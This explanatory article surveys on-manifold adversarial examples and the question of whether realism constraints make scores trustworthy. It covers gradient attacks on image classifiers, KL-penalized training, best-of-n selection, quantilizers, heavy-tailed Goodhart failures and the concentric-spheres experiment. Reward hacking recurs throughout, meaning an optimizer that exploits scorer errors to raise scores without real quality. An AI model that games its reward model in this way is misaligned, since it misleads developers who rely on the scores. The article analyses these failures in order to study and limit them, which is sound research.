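# On-manifold adversarial examples and why realistic inputs do not guarantee correct scores

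## Scorers, optimizers and the data manifold

An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that looks natural and has a clear correct label, but that a machine-learning model gets wrong. It is called "adversarial" because people find such inputs by deliberate search. Researchers first studied these examples to understand why image classifiers fail. The examples now also matter because developers train image generators to earn high scores from other models, and a common safeguard is to keep the generated images realistic. Whether that makes the scores trustworthy depends on how many realistic images the scoring model gets wrong and how easily a search finds them.

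In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and isolated one component of the score it computes for the class "hummingbird". They sorted 9 million ordinary photographs by that component and examined the top 625 that the classifier labelled as hummingbirds. Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird, and three other classifiers made the same mistake. Many of the 77 showed red flowers. The collection held few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers collected some from the photo site Flickr and found feeders without a bird that all four classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Two of these pictures showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is a separate class. Someone using this procedure to find a hummingbird could have received a sharp, real photograph of a flower.

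The classifier in this story is a scorer, a model that gives an input a label or a number. A reward model is also a scorer, since it rates how good an output is. An optimizer is any procedure that looks for inputs with a high score. The sorting is a simple optimizer. Others follow gradients, or train a generator until its outputs score well.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A point picked at random from that space looks like static. Photographs differ from one another in far fewer ways (the object turns, the light changes, the background moves), so researchers picture natural images as a thin, low-dimensional surface inside the space, called the data manifold. A scorer's error set is the set of inputs on the manifold that it gets wrong, including the flowers and feeders. The manifold is an idealization,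 and nobody can say exactly where it ends for real photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses and compression methods leave different traces, which makes it very hard to decide whether a given image is on the manifold.

### Why a search over pixels ends in noise

The better-known kind of failure needs no flowers. Take an image x that a classifier f labels correctly as y, and look for a small change δ such that

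f(x + δ) ≠ y, with no entry of δ larger than ε.

The result is a regular adversarial example. For small colour images, a common choice of ε is 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than about 3% of its range and a person sees no difference. The usual attack computes how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, limits the total change to ε, and repeats. None of these steps refers to what natural images look like.

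Without the limit on δ, the search can start anywhere. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to find images that were unrecognizable to people but that leading networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. In one example, a network labels white static as a lion.

Some arithmetic explains the grainy look. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, considers a picture of a cat that an attack turns into "guacamole". If the direction towards the nearest real picture of guacamole is (1, 0, 0, …, 0), a typical unit vector at right angles to it is (0, x₂, x₃, …, xₙ), where each entry is about 1/√n in size, positive or negative. With 3,072 dimensions, that is roughly 0.02. Almost all directions in pixel space are like this, and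 a step along one of them changes every pixel slightly, with no recognizable pattern.

### How much room lies off the manifold

In March 2026 Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), measured how far this room extends. For a class c they considered every input to which the network gives high confidence:

{x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c|x) > 0.9},

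where D is the number of pixel values. They call this the network's perceptual manifold. "Confident set" is a safer name beside the data manifold, with which it has little in common. To sample from it they started from an image of pure random noise, climbed the gradient of the log-probability of the class, kept the pixel values between 0 and 1, and stopped as soon as the confidence passed the threshold.

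They then measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. It equals 1 when all the variation runs along a single axis and D when it is the same along every axis. The other measure compares each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with the distance to its nearest one. The higher the dimension, the closer this ratio lies to one. With a limited number of samples the method underestimates high dimensions, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

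For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the neighbour method gave about 20 dimensions for the natural images of a class and at least 500 for the confident set. The participation ratios lie much further apart:

| Scorer | Pixel values | Natural images of a class | Confident set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
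| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

Volume grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling the width of a 20-dimensional region multiplies its volume by about a million, and for a 3,060-dimensional region the factor has 922 digits. Salvatore and colleagues call the misalignment between networks and people exponential in this sense.

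CLIP, the last scorer in the table, scores how well an image matches a text. The researchers replaced the confidence threshold with a similarity of 0.6 for this model. Typical photographs of cats score only about 0.3 for a prompt such as "an image of a cat", so they fall well outside the set of images that meet the threshold. White noise scores about 0.25. A prompt of random letters gave a set of the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise.

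Any nonempty region where a continuous function exceeds a threshold has the full number of dimensions, so strictly speaking the confident set of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 dimensions, not 3,060. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and samples that start as random noise and stop at the threshold keep much of their initial spread. This cannot fully explain the high values, because the same procedure gave far lower ones for robust classifiers, which are trained so that small changes to the input do not change the output. Across 18 networks, the measured dimension fell as robustness rose. In the most robust networks, a few classes with participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140 yielded recognizable images of horses, dogs and deer.

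The most important finding for an optimizer is that almost any starting image lies close to images that an ordinary network classifies with high confidence. The researchers found that the distance was slightly shorter when they started from photographs. An optimizer that can change pixels freely therefore reaches a high score long before it produces a recognizable picture of anything.

### Keeping the optimizer realistic

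The obvious way to stop an optimizer from producing noise is to add a realism constraint, which is any rule that keeps its outputs on or near the data manifold.

One way to keep an optimizer's results realistic is to search over latent codes instead of pixels. A latent code is the short list of numbers from which a generator produces an image, so any code the optimizer picks gives an image the generator can make. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) take this approach in *DiG-IN* because, they write, optimization in pixel space leads to adversarial samples. They optimize the inputs of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and treat its outputs as an approximation of the natural images. A related approach takes any image and projects it onto a generator's outputs, replacing it with the nearest image the generator can make. Several proposed defences against adversarial examples do this before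 they classify the image.

Training a generator against a reward model usually includes a penalty on its distance from the base model, which is the generator as it was before that training. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as one probability distribution departs from another. Diffusion models turn noise into an image over many small steps. Guidance adds the gradient of a scorer at each step, while the model's own updates keep moving the image towards natural ones. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that works with off-the-shelf classifiers.

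The current interest in these constraints comes largely from reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. The subtitle of *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) names drift off the data manifold as a root cause of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes among its remedies a KL penalty computed on real data, which keeps the generator near the real images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) calls the penalty towards the base model a common mitigation but adds that it slows the growth of the reward. This slowdown is easy to accept if the lost reward came from noise and artefacts, but the penalty helps less if the scorer also makes mistakes on natural images.

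### From errors off the manifold to errors on it

For some years, the leading explanation of adversarial examples gave little reason to expect such mistakes. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, thought of them as rare, isolated pockets in the space of inputs that ordinary test images almost never hit. The 2026 measurements fit this explanation badly because they found pockets near every image.

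Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity. If a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its pixels, with weights wᵢ, then shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εΣ|wᵢ|. Each pixel contributes little, but there are thousands of them, so the argument explains why high-dimensional inputs are easy to attack. It doesn't explain as well why attacks that take many small, corrected steps beat attacks that take one large step. Salvatore and colleagues note that this suggests the network's local curvature also matters.

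The manifold assumption replaced both. On this view, a network learns from examples on the data manifold, training does not determine its behaviour elsewhere, and adversarial examples are inputs off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues developed this idea into the more detailed dimpled manifold model. In a simplified version, natural images form a flat sheet floating in a cube, with red and blue clusters of training images spread over it. In their simulations, the boundary between "red" and "blue" lay almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that put each cluster on its correct side, rather than standing upright like a wall between the clusters. Training first pulled the boundary close to the sheet and then formed the dimples. Because the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, a very short step up or down crosses the boundary.

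They tested this on real images by splitting adversarial changes into parts along and perpendicular to the manifold, using a compression network to approximate the true manifold. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone almost flipped the label. The part along the manifold had almost no effect on the classifier, although it made sense to a person. On a handwritten 8, for example, it pushed the two loops toward opening, which would make the digit a 2.

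All this supports the claim that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold. It does not follow that a scorer is right about everything on the manifold. In the dimpled model training pushes the boundary to the correct side at the training images, and between them it may still run on the wrong side. Errors on the manifold had in fact already turned up in an artificial dataset when Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, took up the question with drawn images and photographs of faces. They needed a definition first. Let p be the true distribution of images and labels, and let x be an image with label y. An on-manifold adversarial example is a perturbed version x̃ such that

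f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

The scorer gets x̃ wrong, even though the original label is still the most probable one. The probabilities are the true ones, not a model's estimates, and they are defined only where natural images occur, so x̃ must lie on the manifold.

The requirement that the true label stay the same is harder to meet on the manifold than in pixel space. In pixel space a small ε is enough, because a change nobody can see does not turn a 5 into a 6. A search along the manifold makes meaningful changes, and a handwritten 5 whose lower curve gradually closes does become a 6. A classifier that then outputs "6" is correct, so counting the case as a successful attack would be an error. Stutz and colleagues guard against this by using a separate generator for each class, so that a search starting from a 5 should produce only 5s. Kindermans and Staats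 use computer-drawn curves whose label a program can calculate, and they recompute the label after every search.

For photographs, the judges have to be people. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that unambiguously shows either a bird or a bicycle. A defence loses if it confidently gives an image one label when a panel of people unanimously gives it the other, which the organizers call a "confident mistake". This is a stricter test than the formula, under which a picture that is 51% likely to be a 5 and 49% likely to be a 6 still counts as a 5. Unlike the hummingbird feeders, such a picture is borderline, and a person might get it wrong too.

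## What a realism constraint guarantees and what it leaves open

Suppose someone wants a natural picture of a bird. Let p(x) be the probability of the image x among natural images, and let c stand for "shows a bird". Bayes' rule gives the distribution to sample from:

p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x) / p(c).

This is the intended conditional, where p(x) describes how natural the image is, p(c|x) is the probability that it shows a bird, and p(c), the share of natural images that show one, is the same for every x. A realism constraint addresses only p(x). The optimizer relies on a scorer for p(c|x), and the birdless feeders showed that a scorer can be badly wrong about real photographs. Even an exact model of p(x) would leave those mistakes unchanged.

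### How the reward tilt treats errors

Let the scorer's output be r(x) + e(x), where r is the true reward and e is the scorer's error. The usual way to combine a score with realism is the reward tilt, which multiplies the probability of each image by an exponential of its score. With λ for the strength of the tilt, the result is proportional to

p(x) exp(λ[r(x) + e(x)]) = p(x) · exp(λr(x)) · exp(λe(x)).

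If r(x) = ln p(c|x), λ = 1 and the error is zero, the tilt is exactly the intended conditional. It also maximizes a common training objective, the average score minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from p. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with this observation about trained models and traces the formula back to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) describes classifier guidance as an attempt to sample from such a tilt and shows that practical samplers overshoot it.

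Where p(x) is zero, the product is zero however high the score, so the tilt never produces an image that the base distribution excludes. But multiplying by p(x) does not correct the factor exp(λe(x)), which comes from the scorer's error e(x). If two equally natural images have the same true reward and the scorer overrates one by one point, the overrated image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, 148 times as likely at λ = 5, and about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 10.

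*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* holds that training an image generator should ideally exclude impossible images and concentrate probability on the high-reward part of what the pretrained model can already produce. Gradient training does not automatically stay within this limit. The paper proves that a small training step moves an output off the manifold whenever the resulting shift has a component perpendicular to the manifold. Its remedy is to anchor the outputs to preferred samples, which corrects the p(x) part of the formula but leaves e(x) unchanged.

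### Three different demands

Let q be the distribution of the optimizer's outputs. The weakest realism constraint requires q to stay within the support of p, so the optimizer can return only images with p(x) > 0. This puts no limit on error, because an optimizer that returns the same birdless feeder every time satisfies it. The constraint may not even exclude noise, since a generator that turns Gaussian noise into images through a smooth, reversible flow gives every possible image, including static, a density above zero. People who talk about staying in the support therefore usually mean staying where p(x) is not negligible.

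A stricter demand is that q stay close to p. One measure of closeness is the density ratio. If

q(x)/p(x) ≤ M for every x,

then no image is more than M times as frequent among the outputs as in nature. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the optimizer's outputs:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)].

A limit on the KL divergence, measured in nats when using natural logarithms, allows individual images to become far more frequent as long as they make up a small enough part of the output. Both measures limit errors, but the limits loosen as the optimizer gets more room to search.

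The actual goal is q(x) = p(x|c), which itself diverges from p. If one natural image in 100 shows a bird, then every bird image has to become 100 times as frequent, and the KL divergence of q from p is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An optimizer limited to a smaller divergence cannot reach the goal. A developer therefore has to allow some divergence, but a limit on divergence alone does not determine which images the optimizer will make more frequent.

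### One error in 100,000

Best-of-n sampling gives a concrete example. Suppose one natural image in 100 shows a bird, and one in 100,000 shows no bird but still gets the top score. The scorer ranks these errors first, then all the birds, then everything else. It scores 99.999% of natural images correctly, and a test on 10,000 random ones would miss the defect about nine times out of ten.

Suppose we draw n images and keep the one with the highest score. That image shows a bird if the draw includes at least one bird and no errors.

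| n | Draw contains a bird | Draw contains an error | Result shows a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The success rate peaks at 99.2% near n = 690. Below that, a larger n mostly helps to find a bird. Above it, the draws almost certainly include birds already, so extra draws mostly add chances to find an error. At n = 1,000,000 the procedure still returns a natural image every time, but almost never a bird. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same tradeoff in language models, where more samples raise both the chance of a strong response and the chance of one that exploits the reward model's errors.

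Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general form. Let u be an output's rank by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at that rank. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. In the bird example, Q is 0 for most of the range, jumps to 1 at the 98.999th percentile and drops back to 0 at the 99.999th. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q. Best-of-n never gets worse as n grows if the true reward never falls as the score rises, but if Q rises and then falls, V(n) does too.

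They also show why such a defect is hard to notice. Changing the true rewards in the top share δ of scores changes V(n) by at most

R · [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] ≤ R · nδ,

where R is the range of the true reward. With R = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the expression on the left gives the "contains an error" column of the table. A defect in the top share δ stays practically invisible until n approaches 1/δ. By the same reasoning, a developer who has tested a scorer on a pool of 1,000 samples has no assurance about what happens at n = 100,000.

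### How closeness limits the damage

The example also shows how much protection best-of-n gives at moderate n. An image can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n p(x). The density ratio is therefore at most n. Let ε now be the probability under p of the error set, or of the part of it that scores high enough to win. Then

q(error set) ≤ nε.

At n = 1,000 the bound is 1%, almost exactly the true figure. If a developer makes high-scoring errors ten times rarer, the bound drops to 0.1%. Errors this rare hardly matter to someone who draws a few hundred images from a good generator and picks the best.

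A KL budget gives a weaker bound. Let K be the largest permitted KL divergence and a the probability that an output falls in the error set. Sorting images into just two groups, errors and everything else, cannot increase the divergence, so

K ≥ a ln(a/ε) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − ε)].

The terms a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − a) ln(1 − ε) is never negative. What remains is K ≥ a ln(1/ε) − ln 2, or

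a ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

In the bird example, moving the whole output into the error set requires a divergence from p of exactly ln(1/ε), or 11.5 nats. The intended conditional, a perfect bird generator, is 4.6 nats from p. If 4.6 nats is the limit, the bound permits errors in 46% of outputs. That rate is nearly attainable, because a procedure that returns an error 46% of the time and a random natural image otherwise is almost exactly as far from p as the perfect bird generator. Making errors rarer helps only slowly, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. If errors were a thousand times rarer, moving the whole output into the error set would require 18.4 nats instead of 11.5.

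The two measures can be compared directly for best-of-n. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. This number alone guarantees only that errors make up at most 57% of outputs, while the density ratio lowers that limit to 1%.

Gradient search has neither bound. Best-of-n finds errors only as often as p produces them, so n determines how rare an error it can expect to find. A gradient step uses the slope of the score in every latent dimension at once, and a hundred steps can end at an image that a hundred million random draws would not contain. If the steps shrink a cloud of starting codes by 10% in each of 100 dimensions, the codes become (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, times as dense. If the steps move every starting code to one peak of the score, the density ratio has no upper limit, although every output still comes from the generator. The number of steps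 does not set a limit, though a KL penalty can impose one. The risk then depends on how far a typical input lies from the nearest error. In high dimensions that distance can be short even when errors have a tiny total probability, as an experiment with concentric spheres shows.

### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use the density-ratio bound to choose among options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the proposal in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%, whereas a maximizer picks the best one. With that cutoff, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm that the score fails to count is at most 100 times what the base distribution would cause. Taylor proves that quantilizers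 are optimal among strategies that guarantee this kind of limit on expected harm.

In the bird example, the top 1% of images consists of all the errors and nearly all the birds. A random pick from it shows a bird 99.9% of the time, a higher rate than best-of-n achieves for any n. This figure assumes that the quantilizer uses the score cutoff for the top 1% of the whole distribution. If it only picks from the top 1% of the images it has drawn, then with 100 images it is the same as best-of-100 and succeeds 63% of the time, because the draw often contains no bird. With 1,000 images it succeeds about 87% of the time. As the draw grows further, its success rate approaches 99.9%, while that of best-of-n falls towards zero.

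This success depends on choosing the right share. Only one in ten images in the top 10% shows a bird, and the top 1 in 100,000 consists entirely of errors. Choosing the share therefore requires a rough idea of how common the wanted property and the errors are. MIRI adds that the guarantee depends strongly on the base distribution, and that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, where the factors multiply. If each of two choices can become 100 times as likely, a particular pair can become 10,000 times as likely.

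The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the practical objection that quantilizing a generative model adds only a little optimization power to plain sampling and has a large downside. It concludes that developers would probably do better with a bigger model trained for longer. The arithmetic supports this objection, since picking from the top 1% gives only log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection and raises the worst-case loss a hundredfold. The bird example is a favourable case because 6.6 bits happen to be enough. To find a property that one image in a million has, the quantilizer would have to select far beyond the point where errors that occur in one image in 100,000 dominate.

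### Errors without an upper limit

All errors in the example have the same top score. If the size of the error has no limit, its distribution becomes important. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimizing a measure depends critically on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed in its tail. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.)

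Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work this out for models trained with a KL penalty. They write the score as true utility plus error. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e⁻ᵃᵗ. In that case a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. The construction moves a probability of c/t onto outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more, while the KL cost is roughly

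(c/t) · ln(1/P(score > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence from the base model approaches zero as t rises. Suppose the base model's probability of exceeding t is t⁻³. A model that puts one output in 1,000 above t = 1,000 raises its average score by more than 1 point, with a divergence of about 0.013 nats. Putting one output in 100,000 above t = 1,000,000 raises the average by more than 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, almost all outputs stay the same. If the true utility has a light tail, its average approaches a value no better than the base model's.

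The result is limited evidence against KL penalties. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also note that a bounded score, such as a probability, rules out this failure. The scores looked light-tailed in the two open reward models for text that they examined. For one of these models, they searched for high-scoring strings of tokens and found none that would raise the reward much relative to the KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would put a model 13.35 nats away from the base model, which almost never writes such a string, and would add only 0.026 points of reward.

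As the last calculation shows, a KL penalty depends on how rare an output is under the base model. Producing the nonsensical string 1% of the time adds 13.35 nats to the penalty, while producing a natural error with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 at the same rate adds about 0.06. The penalty therefore strongly discourages nonsense but does little to discourage ordinary-looking mistakes.

Light tails do help under favourable conditions. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher utility. Gui and colleagues reach a finer result for best-of-n with a bounded true reward and independent error. It turns on how much less likely an error becomes when it has to be one point larger:

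- With Gaussian errors, each further point is harder to explain by luck than the one before. A very high score therefore points to a truly good output, and best-of-n keeps improving.
- With Laplace errors, each further point costs the same factor, so very high scores stop carrying new information and the true reward reaches a plateau. If 1% of images are birds with reward 1, the rest have reward 0 and the Laplace scale is 0.25, the plateau lies at 36% birds.
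- With heavy-tailed errors, each further point eventually costs almost nothing. Extreme scores say nothing about quality, and the result returns to the base rate of 1%.

These guarantees require independence, but a scorer's errors usually depend on what is in the image. Kwa and colleagues consider a case where true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and errors are normal with standard deviation 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of utility, but very high scores come almost entirely from that middle range, where large errors are possible, so the average utility of the top scorers cannot be much above 1. Gui and colleagues prove that if Gaussian errors are most spread out where the true reward is lowest, best-of-n ends up worse than a random pick.

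### Imperfect reward models and the limits of search

Work on language models since 2025 asks how much true reward any selection method can extract from an imperfect scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build their answer on coverage, which measures how readily the base model already produces the kind of output one wants. Let q* be the target distribution. Its coverage coefficient C is the average of q*(x)/p(x) over outputs drawn from q*. For the intended distribution of bird pictures, C = 100. Let m be the scorer's mean squared error on outputs of the base model. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

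C/n + √(nm).

The first term shrinks because a larger draw is more likely to contain a good output, and the second grows because a larger draw is also more likely to contain outputs that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss does grow like the second term. They then prove that, for every method that works from the same scorer, some combination of scorer and true reward forces a loss of at least ¼√(Cm). In the bird example, where m is 1/100,000, this minimum is 0.8 percentage points. No amount of computation can remove it, because the scores alone are not enough to identify which of them are wrong.

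The same paper's method, InferenceTimePessimism, weights images linearly by score instead of exponentially, as the reward tilt does. An image's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and images below the threshold get no weight. This rule solves the training problem above when the KL divergence is replaced with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. For scores with range R, the density ratio can reach exp(λR) under the exponential tilt, which is about 22,000 at λ = 10 and R = 1. Under the linear rule, it is at most proportional to R divided by the penalty's strength. InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee does not get worse as n grows, and it matches the floor up to a constant factor when the penalty has the right strength.

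Linear weighting, the cautious rule, also has a drawback. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, find that it wastes good candidates when high scores are rare, and that best-of-n is the better choice there. When many candidates score near the maximum, linear weighting is safer. Their method estimates the shape of the score distribution for each prompt and moves between the two rules accordingly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question the use of average true reward as the measure of success. If the aim is instead to win pairwise comparisons, a properly tuned best-of-n is optimal and earlier alternatives are not. It is still open to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that provably removes the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, a selection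 method that very closely approximates the reward tilt when scores are uniformly distributed, and HedgeTune, a tuning procedure that looks for the settings at which selection works best.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, making 65 combinations. High-scoring answers did worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model did best when picking from two answers (n = 2) and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others did worse than a random pick from the start, with losses between 7.6 and 17.1 points. In a separate test on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each, none of the four reward models declined significantly when given both the question and the answer.

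This is good evidence that modest selection with current reward models usually helps. It cannot reveal errors like those in the bird example, because a pool of 32 answers will rarely contain anything that occurs once in 100,000. The same data also give reason to doubt that the danger can be detected from the scores alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a measure of how widely the top scores spread reached only 0.36 at predicting where a cap on n would help. Checking whether the top-scoring answers were right reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97, but both require correct labels, which are not available during optimization.

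### Generators conditioned on the request

The strongest objection to all this is that it starts from the wrong distribution. Few developers draw from all natural images and search for birds. They ask a text-to-image model for a bird, and the model then samples from its own estimate of p(x|c). By Bayes' rule, such a model contains a classifier of its own:

p̂(c|x) = p̂(x|c) p̂(c) / p̂(x),

where the hats mark the generator's estimates. An image without a bird now has to get past both this implied classifier and the scorer. That is a much stronger constraint than realism, and a perfect conditional generator would make the search for a bird unnecessary.

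Conditioning on the request can make search much safer or much more dangerous with the same scorer, depending on whether the generator and the scorer misclassify the same images. It multiplies the frequency of each image by about p̂(c|x)/p(c), which is 100 for a clear picture of a bird. If the generator gives the scorer's error images a 0.1% chance of being birds, their frequency falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of encountering one. If the generator also classifies them as birds, their frequency rises to 1 in 1,000 and the chance of encountering one is 63%, even though a single draw would show a bird 99.9% of the time.

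A generator could plausibly make the same mistakes as a classifier. The four classifiers all labelled birdless feeders "hummingbird", and a generator trained on captioned photographs may well associate feeders with hummingbirds too. Whether a particular generator does so has to be tested, because it cannot be derived from the formula. Giving the request more influence does not remove such errors. Classifier-free guidance, which pushes each sampling step towards the request without a separate classifier, amounts to tilting by the generator's implied classifier. Any error in that classifier therefore grows with the strength of the guidance, just as e(x) does in the reward tilt.

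The theory of best-of-n already accounts for this objection, because Huang and colleagues define p as the distribution of responses to a given prompt and measure the scorer's error on those responses. Their bounds, including the term that grows with n, therefore apply to conditional generators. A good conditional generator improves coverage, so less search is necessary, and it may also reduce the error. The remaining risk is in requests that the generator follows poorly, such as those for an unusual number or arrangement of objects, where developers have most reason to search. For these requests, the generator's estimate of p(x|c) is weak by assumption, so the result depends mostly on the scorer. When the score measures general appeal, the request does not specify the wanted property, so the generator's estimate provides no second check on the scorer.

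## Rare errors on the manifold in the concentric spheres experiment

A scorer can pass a test on millions of random inputs and still have an error close to almost every one of them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this clearly in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, where they trained networks to classify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. A formula describes this data manifold exactly and gives the true label of every point on it. Later papers often cite the work by its original title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

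### The task and the search

The inputs are points in a 500-dimensional space. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and each point is labelled by its sphere. The researchers generated each point by drawing 500 random numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3. A classifier can label every point correctly by comparing the vector's length with a threshold between the two radii. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that with the threshold at 1.15, no change shorter than 0.15 can cause a mistake.

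Gilmer and colleagues trained the main network, which had two hidden layers, on 50 million different points. They then tested it on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, and found no errors. This result supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 7 million, with 95% confidence, but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

The researchers then searched for errors as follows:

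1. Start from a random point on one of the spheres.
2. Compute how the network's loss for the correct label responds to each coordinate, and take a step of size 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. The step leaves the sphere, so rescale the vector to its original length.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times. To find a nearby error, stop at the first point that the network misclassifies. To find the worst one, use all the steps.

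The rescaling keeps every point the search can return exactly as realistic as its starting point, because each sphere has the same density everywhere. It also preserves the true label, which depends only on the point's length.

The search still found errors on the inner sphere, at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart, so a typical point is about seven times closer to an error than to any other point in a sample of that size. The nearest errors may be even closer, since gradient search does not always find them.

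Two-dimensional slices through the space show why the random test missed these errors. The network's boundary was almost a perfect circle midway between the spheres in a slice along two random directions. In a slice along the directions of two worst-case errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice cut the outer sphere, but such a slice contains practically none of the sphere's surface.

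### Why rare errors are close to almost everything

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there, and d(E) the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that for any classifier with p at least 0.5 and below 1,

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n),

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The O allows for a constant factor, but in the researchers' simulations Φ⁻¹(p)/√n itself closely matched the largest possible distance.

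The proof uses an isoperimetric theorem, which identifies the shape of a given size that has the least space close to it. On a sphere this shape is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. A fixed share of errors is therefore farthest from the average point when the errors all form one cap, so the limit on average distance for caps holds for every classifier.

In high dimensions, even a cap is close to most points on the sphere. With n = 500, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Whichever way the cap faces, almost all points therefore lie within about 0.1 of the equator halfway between the cap's center and the opposite pole. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above this equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point needs to move only about that far to enter it.

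| Accuracy on the inner sphere | Error rate | Φ⁻¹(p) | Largest mean distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 |

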